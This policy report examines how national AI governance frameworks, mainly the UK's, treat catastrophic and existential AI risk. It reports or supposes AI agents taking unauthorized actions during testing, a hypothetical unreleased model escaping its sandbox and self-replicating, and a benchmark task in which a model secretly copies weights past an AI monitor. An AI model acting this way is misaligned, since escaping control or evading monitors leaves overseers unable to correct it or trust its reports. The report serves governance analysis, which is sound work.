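# How national AI governance frameworks treat catastrophic and existential risk

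## Catastrophic risk, existential risk and the kinds of AI framework

A national AI governance framework is the set of laws, executive orders, standards and policy statements through which a government tries to direct how companies and public bodies build and use AI. More than 80 countries published an official AI strategy between 2017 and mid-2025 (Radu 2026, *Charting the AI Landscape*). Much AI policy deals with familiar concerns such as privacy, security and transparency, but some also deals with the possibility that advanced AI could kill people on a very large scale or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. Some governments do not mention this possibility, and those that do give very different powers to the bodies responsible for it.

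An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system that permanently seized the world's infrastructure would be an existential disaster even if most people survived. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive. For example, a terrorist group might use a chatbot to help make a pathogen that kills several million people, but the world would recover over some decades. Legislators can hold an inquiry and change the law after a catastrophe, but they have to deal with an existential risk beforehand.

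Systemic risk, a term of EU law, includes smaller harms than catastrophic risk does. In the EU AI Act of 2024, it means the risk of large-scale harm arising from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. If thousands of European firms ran on the same model, and a weakness in it let attackers shut down hospitals and payment systems in five countries on one day, that would be a systemic harm but not a catastrophe on the scale of the pandemic above. The EU's list of systemic risks also extends to the largest harms. In finance, systemic risk has a different meaning, the risk that a banking system will fail.

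Policy documents often do not distinguish between catastrophic and existential risk. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has a single entry for "catastrophic and existential risks" in its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The entry covers widespread consequences that are difficult to reverse and that could threaten humanity's long-term survival and development. It is unclear whether a pandemic that killed a million people would fit that wording. Some US states avoid this problem by defining catastrophic risk in terms of numbers of deaths and dollars of damage.

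### Routes to large-scale harm

Misuse is the easiest route to describe because it starts with a person who intends harm. Four US senators warned in 2024 that advanced AI could one day help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects this statement and others from both countries. Specialists use the term uplift when a model supplies knowledge, planning or troubleshooting that an attacker lacks, so that a group that would have failed succeeds. Policy documents usually abbreviate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. AI can assist cyberattacks in a similar way, but an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also execute much of the attack itself.

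Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can cause harm even if nobody intends it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the most severe version, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with humanity's collective interests and disempowers people in the process, probably leading to human extinction. The paper describes this as the default result of building superintelligence in the near term, where superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks.

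Researchers disagree about how much weight the idea of loss of control deserves. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of loss of control only weakly plausible, but argues that governance cannot rest on probability estimates alone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the term has no agreed definition. The lack of a definition matters more to legislators than to researchers, because a legal duty needs a trigger that a court can recognise.

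Governments have named loss of control as a risk of AI. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments signed, mentions intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". In 2024 TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, told providers of generative AI to be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act lists loss of control as a systemic risk.

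*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also identifies war between great powers as a route to catastrophe, but civilian frameworks mostly don't address it. The EU AI Act excludes systems that companies place on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) finds comparable exclusions across the jurisdictions it covers. It uses "middle powers" to mean jurisdictions, such as the UK, Korea, Brazil and the EU, that host no developer of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability.

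Catastrophe could also come slowly, without any single event to mark it. People and institutions could hand decisions to AI systems piece by piece, each step sensible on its own, until human wishes have little influence on what happens. Governments rarely describe this as a route to catastrophe. The closest category in the World Internet Conference report is "social cognition and structural risks", whose effects it describes as gradually accumulating in areas such as employment and education. The report separates this category from the catastrophic one and recommends sustained monitoring for it. For harms that are hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment and the option of shutdown.

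### Rules for uses and rules for models

Much AI safety regulation applies to a specific use. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) gives two US examples: the Food and Drug Administration classifies AI-driven medical devices by their implications for patient safety, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration deals with self-driving vehicles. A rule on hiring tools works the same way. The regulator knows who uses the product, on whom and for what, so it can check whether the tool rejects qualified women and penalise the company that sold it or the employer that relied on it. Classifying uses is difficult, though. The same paper cites the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which analysed more than 100 AI systems and could not determine for 40% of them whether they belonged in the high-risk class.

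Regulating a model means placing duties on its developer before anyone knows what customers will do with it. The technical reason for doing this, as Schwab and colleagues explain, is that a developer fixes a model's capabilities in training and every system built on the model inherits them. Because one model serves many purposes, no single application reveals all its capabilities. A health regulator could test an AI receptionist for medical errors and never learn that the underlying model can help someone culture a virus.

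Some dangers arise before an AI system is put to use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two developers each published accounts of agents that took unauthorized action against real systems and people during capability testing. The Institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. Rules for deployers, the businesses that put a system to use, don't apply to such tests because the tests have no deployer or customer.

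Other dangers are not clearly any one regulator's responsibility. A model that helps design a pathogen is not a medical device, a financial service or a vehicle, so the medicines, financial and transport regulators can each correctly say that it is outside their remit.

The same difficulty shows up in the wording of bans. A government can ban a capability (what a system can do), a use (what people do with it) or an outcome (what they cause). A ban on a capability implies testing before release, a ban on a use implies policing conduct, and a ban on an outcome implies incident reports and liability once the damage exists. Enforcement after the fact does little good when the harm is on the scale of a pandemic. But in the middle-power sample, Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

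Rules for models can be hard to enforce when the developer is in another country. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, holds that states without a frontier developer have little prospect of binding American ones and should concentrate on how AI models are deployed. He may well be right that these states have little leverage, but a rule about deployment in Brazil or Britain does not address a failure inside a laboratory in California.

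### Principles, statutes and executive instruments

Frameworks also differ in legal force. A principles-based framework gives existing bodies general principles to apply and creates no new legal duties for developers. Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) describe Australia's approach this way in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*. A statute-based framework, such as the EU AI Act, puts duties, thresholds and penalties into legislation. An executive framework relies on instructions from a president or a government to its own departments. In 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies to adopt minimum risk-management practices for high-impact AI systems. A president can issue such an instruction, and a successor can withdraw it, without a vote in the legislature. It also binds agencies more readily than private developers.

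Most countries mix these forms, but voluntary measures are more common than binding ones. Only 22% of the provisions in the middle-power study are in binding law. Japan and Kenya have provisions in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues examined (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but Schwab and colleagues code none of these provisions as hard law.

Statutes aimed at AI models often use a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which duties apply. This is convenient to administer because a developer knows how much computation a model's training used before releasing it, but that amount is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

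### Four questions to ask of a framework

National AI frameworks can be compared on whether the government names catastrophic or existential risk, what brings a model under a duty, and which body is responsible for the risk. They can also be compared on what that body can compel or stop. A framework can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

Officials put money and staff into the risks their mandate names. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* contrasts the Korea AI Safety Institute, whose mandate includes loss of control, with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works mainly on CBRN and cyber dangers. If an early sign of loss of control appeared in both countries, the Korean institute would have the clearer reason to pursue it.

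The trigger for a duty may be a written description, the kind of content a model produces, a compute threshold, or an authority's decision to designate a particular model. Seventeen of the twenty middle-power jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a sub-class of it, and fifteen of those rely on a description, a type of content or both. Only the EU and Korea add a capability trigger and a power to designate. In the other fifteen, developers have to judge whether the definition fits their model. Three quarters of the binding instruments that Schwab and colleagues mapped impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI.

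Here, a body holds a risk if its job is to keep that risk under review and answer for it. Four in five of the bodies in the same study had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so the institution holding the risk was usually designed for something else.

Powers over developers range from asking questions to demanding documents, testing a model, and ordering a developer to withhold or withdraw it. Almost every evaluation body in the middle-power sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, and fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The World Internet Conference reached a similar result with a different method, scoring 24 countries on 22 indicators using information public by 31 August 2026. Most did relatively well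 on institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents and near misses. Both studies were based on documents rather than observation of regulators at work, so they may understate the influence of bodies that rely on persuasion.

### Counts of mentions in national documents

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many national AI strategies mention human extinction or global catastrophe, and the closest studies count other things. Such a count would show directly how often governments name these risks in their strategies.

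Koundouri and colleagues measured how often ten keywords, including "risk", "safe", "privacy" and "ethic", occur in official AI documents from ten countries, the EU and several international organisations. They chose countries whose documents were openly available online. "Risk" makes up 0.885% of the words in the EU AI Act and 0.046% of those in the Chinese text. The keywords don't include "extinction" or "catastrophe", and "risk" may refer to a biased loan decision as well as to a pandemic. The researchers also report that none of the official AI laws they examined contains the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas. That result depends on the choice of documents, since the UK's 2021 National AI Strategy mentions the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence".

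In a larger project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative used language models to rate about 1,000 documents against a standard list of AI risks. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency have the widest coverage. AI welfare, risks from interacting AI systems, economic and cultural devaluation, centralisation of power and environmental harm have the least. Weapons and loss of control fall in between. Two of the least-covered risks, devaluation and centralisation of power, are close to the slow route described above.

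These rankings are rough. Most of the documents come from the United States, many are only proposals, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that its validation is still under way. The language models tend to mark a document as covering a risk whenever it uses governance vocabulary. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents.

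Schwab and colleagues coded provisions instead of words. A provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift was enough to include an instrument in their study, even if the instrument never defined general-purpose AI. Neither risk appears in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which they identify as the only binding international treaty on AI. South Africa had no qualifying instrument after its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for their range and left out the United States and China, so the study's proportions do not apply to the world as a whole.

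Even a reliable count of mentions can overstate how thoroughly documents cover a risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) scored US federal documents in the AGORA archive that were active between January 2020 and January 2026 on whether they mentioned each of 24 risks and in how much detail. Most documents that mention a risk devote no more than a few sentences to it. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it meet the study's threshold for good coverage.

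## The UK's regulator-led model and the risks no regulator owns

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said in a short passage that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals do not match what people want. Over the next three years, the government named extreme risks from AI in a white paper, a set of scientific papers and an international declaration, and founded an institute to test advanced models. But by the general election of July 2024, Parliament had given no UK body a specific power to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model.

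This resulted largely from the UK's choice of framework. Under its regulator-led model, a form of the principles-based framework, existing sector regulators govern AI where people use it.

### From long-term risk to "hypothetical" risk

The governance chapter of the 2021 strategy ends with ten actions, two of which aimed to improve the government's understanding of extreme risk. The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI safety, which included checking how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also work with national security staff, the armed forces and leading researchers to "understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The only legal power mentioned in this passage was the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block company takeovers or attach conditions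 to them. Ministers could use it to stop a hostile state from acquiring a British AI laboratory, but it does not regulate what the laboratory builds.

In the same chapter, the government defended its policy, in place since 2018, of leaving AI to sector regulators. It argued that many of the harms people blame on AI are extensions of older problems, and that AI's uses are so varied that any general law would leave the detail to be settled case by case. It also argued that regulators were already responding, and could do so faster than ministers could agree on a regime for every sector. These are good reasons not to write one law for both mortgage algorithms and cancer scans, but they are weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, because the detail then varies little between sectors. The government conceded that overlapping mandates created "the potential for issues to fall between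 the gaps", and promised a white paper in early 2022 that would reconsider the approach.

The UK government's earlier, shorter policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (July 2022), proposed that regulators focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with ...". This is sensible advice for most of a regulator's work. The medicines regulator, for example, shouldn't delay software that reads lung scans because of a purely hypothetical failure. But the advice groups hypothetical risks with low ones, and an AI-assisted pandemic, though hypothetical in 2022, was about as serious as anything a government plans for. Ministers also wanted the framework to address issues where there was "clear evidence of real risk". A regulator that applied this test strictly would have had no reason to look at a catastrophe that had not yet happened.

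The paper describes risks including algorithmic bias, deepfakes and failures in critical infrastructure, but not artificial general intelligence. The UK government also rejected a fixed central list of risks, arguing that it would date quickly and would treat similar-looking applications alike even when their dangers differed. It said regulators should try guidance or voluntary measures first, but that it might consider new powers for them, by exception, where this was the only viable way to deal with "a high-impact risk".

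### Five principles and a central risk function

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) sets out five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators were to work out what each principle meant in their own field, publish guidance, and use the powers they already had. In one worked example, a fictional recruitment firm uses software to shortlist job applicants. The equality and data protection regulators and the inspectorate for employment agencies would write joint guidance, from which the firm would learn how to check the software for bias.

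Regulators' existing powers varied. As the UK government had noted in 2022, the Information Commissioner's Office could fine a company for breaking data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine one for breaking equality law. The principles had no legal force. The government expected to introduce a statutory duty, when parliamentary time allowed, requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. It would drop the plan if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without the duty. Even under the duty, a regulator could consider a principle and decide that its sector needed no action. Some regulators had already told ministers that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles. The duty had not become law by the 2024 election.

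UK ministers decided against creating a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and conflict with existing expert bodies. They also declined to assign rules or risk levels to whole sectors or technologies, while the EU was sorting AI systems into legal risk tiers. The UK government said a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same regulation as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

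Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, fitted this scheme badly. The government acknowledged in a case study that they were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". It judged specific regulation of them premature and warned that putting too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation. In the same case study, it raised a more interventionist idea: the government could monitor how much computing power developers used for training, possibly with a statutory duty to report models above a certain size. Ministers asked for views on measuring compute in the consultation on the white paper, but did not bring in a reporting duty.

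The government proposed a set of central functions, which it would run itself at first, to deal with what individual regulators might miss. One of them would assess AI risks across the whole economy. In Box 3.2 of the white paper, ministers explained that many AI risks do not fall neatly within one regulator's remit and could go unaddressed. A central risk function would let the government monitor "high impact but low probability" risks. The two examples in the box are "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and AI biosecurity risks. In the next paragraph, ministers cautioned that a pro-innovation approach involves tolerating a certain degree of risk instead of intervening in every case.

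The function would identify, assess, prioritise and monitor risks. Its staff would keep an AI risk register, help small regulators that had no AI experts, and study how other industries record failures and near misses. If they prioritised a risk outside every regulator's remit, they would "identify measures that could be taken to address the gap". The government's example was an update to a regulator's remit. The staff could recommend such an update but had no power to make one. Elsewhere in the white paper, the government wrote that its approach did not currently involve or anticipate extending any regulator's remit.

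Ministers were confident that Parliament could step in where necessary, and they cited self-driving vehicles as an example of how government deals with a gap in regulation. British road safety law relied on licensing human drivers, which could not work when software did the driving, and regulators could not solve this by themselves. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, about six years after the government had asked the Law Commissions to review the law. That pace would be slow for an AI model whose abilities change with each release, though it is tolerable for a product that manufacturers introduce gradually on public roads.

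### A model that escapes before release

Suppose a company in London is testing an unreleased model. The model finds a flaw in the test environment, copies itself to servers the company does not control, and continues to run there. The company notices two days later. It cannot shut the copy down and isn't sure what the copy is doing. Under the UK's 2023 framework, it is hard to find anyone who could make the company act.

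Each regulator would have to start from its own statute. The Information Commissioner's Office could investigate if the model had taken or exposed personal data, but only how the data was handled. The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, and this company is not one. The medicines regulator would have no medical device to assess, and the Competition and Markets Authority would have no product on the market to examine. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has online safety powers over services that people use, and an unreleased model has no users. The police could investigate unauthorised access to the servers, but the Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes people who intend to gain such access, and nobody at the company had that intent.

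The Health and Safety Executive probably has the best claim. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect the public, as well as their staff, from health and safety risks that their work creates. An inspector can prohibit an activity that carries a risk of serious personal injury, and a bold one might try to apply this power to the company's testing. But the Executive's plans for AI, as the UK government described them in 2022, were for research on workplace health and safety. An inspector would also have to hear of the escape first, and the white paper created no duty to report it.

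Next, staff in the central risk function could enter the escape in the register, rate it as a priority, ask the regulators which of them was responsible, and tell ministers that none of them was. They could not demand the company's logs, examine the model, or order the company to stop testing similar models. Ministers could ask the company to cooperate, and most companies probably would. If it refused, ministers would need a new Act of Parliament or, in a grave enough emergency, temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and both would come late. If the company were in California, even a UK regulator with a suitable remit might struggle, because the white paper did not change the territorial reach of existing law.

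The framework would have worked better for a risk that developed more slowly. If researchers had found over a couple of years that models were getting better at evading controls, the central function could have warned ministers in time for Parliament to act.

### What the risk registers contain

The government did set up the central function. In its February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, ministers reported that they were building a new multidisciplinary team to assess and monitor AI risks across sectors. They promised a targeted consultation on the "cross-economy AI risk register" with regulators, academics, civil society and industry. No public version of the register seems to have appeared before the election five months later. It may still have guided officials, but outsiders could not check whether it had an entry for loss of control, how likely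 officials thought this was, or which department they expected to deal with it.

The National Risk Register is the government's main public list of dangers to the country. The August 2023 edition covers 89 acute risks, such as pandemics, terrorist attacks and floods, and rates the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst-case scenario for each. It classes AI as a chronic risk rather than one of the 89 acute risks. Chronic risks are continuing challenges that wear down the economy, society or national security over time, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

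This classification suits some AI harms, such as a steady growth in disinformation, but it poorly fits the escape described above, which would happen on a particular day and might require a response within hours. This matters because officials use the worst-case scenarios to plan. A hospital or local council can use the pandemic entry to estimate how many beds or staff it would need. The 2023 edition has no equivalent entry for an AI system that people can no longer control.

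### The October 2023 papers and the Bletchley Declaration

The government gave a more detailed account of extreme risk in October 2023, as it prepared for an international summit on AI safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks*, with a section on loss of control. It describes two ways this might happen: people might hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems, or the systems might act to increase their own influence and reduce human control.

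In an annex titled *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, the Government Office for Science concluded that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems that people had failed to align or control, although many experts thought this highly unlikely. The Office said that to pose such a threat, a system would need to get some control over something with large effects, such as weapons or financial systems, and then manipulate it while defeating people's attempts to stop it.

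This is more useful than the sentence in the 2021 strategy because it gives officials something to look for. A financial regulator could ask which trading or payment systems an AI agent can operate without a person's approval. Even a very unlikely event can justify preparation if it would kill everyone, so the opinion of the many experts does not settle how much a government should do. The National Risk Register already includes events that officials consider improbable.

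Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set out the government's position in a speech on 26 October. He mentioned the possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely, told people not to lose sleep over it, and announced that the UK would not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

At the Bletchley Park summit the following week, the participating governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration. It refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", so it is milder on this point than the UK's own white paper. It assigns developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety,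 but is not binding on them or on the signatories.

The other commitments from the summit were also voluntary. The UK government reported a few months later that leading developers had agreed to share their most powerful models with governments for testing, and that the UK's new AI Safety Institute would lead the British side of that work. In the escape example, government testers might have found the model's abilities earlier if the company had chosen to give them access before its own tests went wrong.

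### The case for binding rules and the case for waiting

By February 2024 ministers accepted that general-purpose models were a problem for a framework organised around uses. The government's consultation response set out a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose AI, roughly the same category as frontier models. The requirements would make developers accountable for the safety of these systems, while sector regulators would continue to deal with uses. Ministers wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", and they listed biosecurity and AI alignment among the most pressing future risks.

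The government's condition that the risks and remedies be properly understood before Parliament acted was also its main reason for waiting. It argued that acting sooner would lose the country some of the benefits of AI and make it harder to adapt to new dangers. It said it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", and gave no date. Its white paper a year earlier had cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, which warned that rushed regulation would risk stifling innovation. The government also pointed out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported its approach.

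The argument about understanding has some merit. A statute written in 2021 around the AI products of the time would have done little to regulate general-purpose models, and the EU had to add rules for them to its published draft. Experts also disagreed about when artificial general intelligence might arrive. According to the glossary of the response, some companies thought it achievable within twenty years, while other experts thought it many decades away, if it was possible at all. The support of the four companies is weaker evidence, since a framework without duties on developers burdens them very little.

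For the time being, ministers put money into the existing regulators, announcing £10 million to build up their AI expertise. They also asked a number of regulators to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024. Each document would describe its regulator's own field, so a risk outside every field was unlikely to get much attention in any of them.

Critics replied that the gaps already existed and needed no more study. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, argued in July 2023 that large parts of the economy had no regulator or were only partly covered, so it was unclear who would apply the principles there. In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed existential risk among twelve challenges for AI governance. It urged ministers to include a tightly focused AI bill in that autumn's King's Speech,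 which sets out the government's planned legislation, but they did not. After the February response, the Institute warned that further delay could leave the UK powerless to prevent harm or even to respond to it properly.

The committee took a more moderate position in its final report in May 2024. It called the £10 million for regulators clearly insufficient but did not demand immediate legislation. It recommended that the next government be ready to legislate if existing law, the regulators' own work and the developers' voluntary commitments proved inadequate.

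Much of this dispute is about how a government learns about a risk. Developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, and they usually have it before anyone else. In March 2023, ministers had themselves suggested a duty to report large training runs. Officials would have learned from these reports which companies were training the largest models and when, and the government could have required them without first settling its view of the risks or the remedies. Without that duty, the UK depended on companies' goodwill for much of the information it needed to decide whether to legislate.

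Ministers could fairly answer that the companies were cooperating in early 2024. It was harder to know whether a company would still cooperate after a serious failure, when the information would be most important and most embarrassing to disclose. The Conservatives lost the July 2024 election without having introduced a bill on the subject. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but had still not delivered them by the autumn of 2026.

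## The UK's AI Security Institute and the debate over binding law

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is mainly responsible for monitoring extreme AI risk in the UK. Its staff test advanced models, often before release, and tell ministers and developers what they find. They cannot block a release or require a company to hand over a model. Rishi Sunak's government set up the Institute on those terms in 2023, and neither Keir Starmer nor Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has changed them.

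### A testing body that is not a regulator

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the new body's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances ...". Staff would evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research, and help governments, companies and researchers share information voluntarily.

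The early evaluations would cover misuse (such as help with cybercrime or biological weapons), effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. For loss of control, testers would look for a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track whether developers could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which the Institute publicly warned about three years later.

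The government gave two main reasons for testing advanced models itself. Most testing took place inside the companies that built the models, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that only a government could supply.

The same document stated that the Institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Ministers pointed out that evaluations might miss some of a model's capabilities or fail to show that its safeguards worked. That is a good reason not to issue safety certificates, because the public would trust a government certificate more than the science justified. It is a weaker reason for denying the Institute power to intervene, since a test can reveal a danger even if no test can prove safety. In practice the Institute keeps extreme risk under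 review, but a minister is accountable for the response.

### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, that the new name better reflected the Institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and his department would deal with bias through other programmes.

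This narrowed the Institute's founding remit, which had included evaluating biased outputs and discrimination. Kyle also added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were openly released.

Some technology experts were concerned by the new emphasis on crime and national security, according to The Independent's *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put 'humans at heart'*. Kyle's statements don't suggest that a security body would study hostile states and criminals and neglect models that cause harm without anyone intending it. His letter ended with the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves", and in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* he listed the ways AI could undermine human control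 among the subjects his scientists were studying. He also said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the Institute's work "won't change", which seems to have been roughly true for extreme risk.

The AI Security Institute's later programme, set out in *Our Research Agenda*, covers cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. The autonomous systems team investigates whether models could escape their controls and whether they would try. It borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with a failure and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The researchers then break a dangerous ability into smaller ones and write a test for each.

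One benchmark for self-replication has 50 tasks. In one of them, a model has to complete a legitimate job while secretly copying out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It succeeds only if a second AI system, acting as a judge, doesn't notice. The AI Security Institute also tracks simplified versions of self-replication and of AI research in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

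The research agenda describes the Institute as an "independent technical partner" to AI companies. Its researchers tell developers about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and suggest fixes. A developer may speak more freely to a partner than to an inspector, and may correct a fault sooner. But the testers need to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. The Institute keeps some of its methods and aims secret for security reasons, so the public cannot easily tell how often developers have rejected its advice.

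### Access by agreement

The AI Security Institute lists pre-release testing of leading AI systems among its main activities. This testing relies on promises that developers made at Bletchley, not on statute, so a company could stop taking part, or give testers less time with a model than they need, without breaking any law on AI.

In 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest American frontier models, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced on 12 October that the Institute had resumed testing, and gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon as an example. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the Institute again had access to major US models before release.

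The block would have required a developer to keep British testers out even if it wanted them to examine its model, whereas the usual worry about voluntary agreements is that a company will withdraw. While the block lasted, UK officials had to rely on what developers and American testers chose to tell them about the affected models, which was the kind of dependence the Institute's founders had wanted to end.

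A UK statute would only partly solve this. Parliament could make access for testers a condition of selling a model in Britain. A US company ordered by its own government to withhold access would then have to stay out of the British market. That would give both sides a reason to negotiate, but British businesses would lose the model in the meantime. Narayan acknowledged the dependence in his speech, calling it a matter of national security and democratic power.

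### The 2024 manifesto promise

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Conservative ministers had described similar targeted requirements as a future option that February, but Labour committed to introducing them.

No government bill followed. In March 2025 a government spokesperson told The Independent that ministers were still committed to legislation and would launch a public consultation "in due course". Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had just reintroduced his own bill to create an AI Authority, complained that "all has gone quiet" since the King's Speech.

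Ministers have not given one clear reason for the delay. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a plea to fellow Labour supporters, blamed "competing priorities". One of these was copyright, which dominated the long dispute between the two Houses over the Data (Use and Access) Bill. American opposition may also have mattered. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that more than 100 parliamentarians campaigned in December 2025 for Starmer to resist pressure from the United States. Their suspicion that this pressure influenced ministers is reasonable, but it is not evidence that it did.

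By then the official position had come to resemble the previous government's. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology maintained that AI was already regulated. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 3 December, Narayan (2025) accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and said the Institute's role was to build an evidence base. The department was right about many uses of AI, but the manifesto promise was about the companies that develop the models.

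### Two committees ask for a bill

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. It wanted the bill to address the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A human rights approach begins with harm to individuals, such as an unfair decision about someone's benefits. It can extend to catastrophe, because governments have duties to protect life, but it does not by itself determine which models are dangerous enough for a regulator to stop.

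In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a more detailed report, *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and identifies ten weaknesses in UK safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, these include having no legal powers to access models, no independent checks on developers' safety claims, no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and no powers to halt unsafe development. Developers told the MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and judged whether it had met it.

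The committee wants a new regulator with legal powers to pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment, and suspend services. In the previous section, a London company's unreleased model copied itself to outside servers. Under the committee's proposal, the company would have had to report the escape, and the regulator could have ordered it to stop testing similar models. The power to suspend a service would be less useful against a copy already running elsewhere.

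The LabourList article proposes that the AI Security Institute enforce such rules, because it already has the expertise. The committee prefers a separate regulator. Under its plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. A separate regulator would let the Institute remain a partner to developers, who might be less candid with a body that could fine them. But the regulator would compete with the Institute for the same small group of specialists, and the committee itself noted that the Institute depends on attracting talent.

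### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

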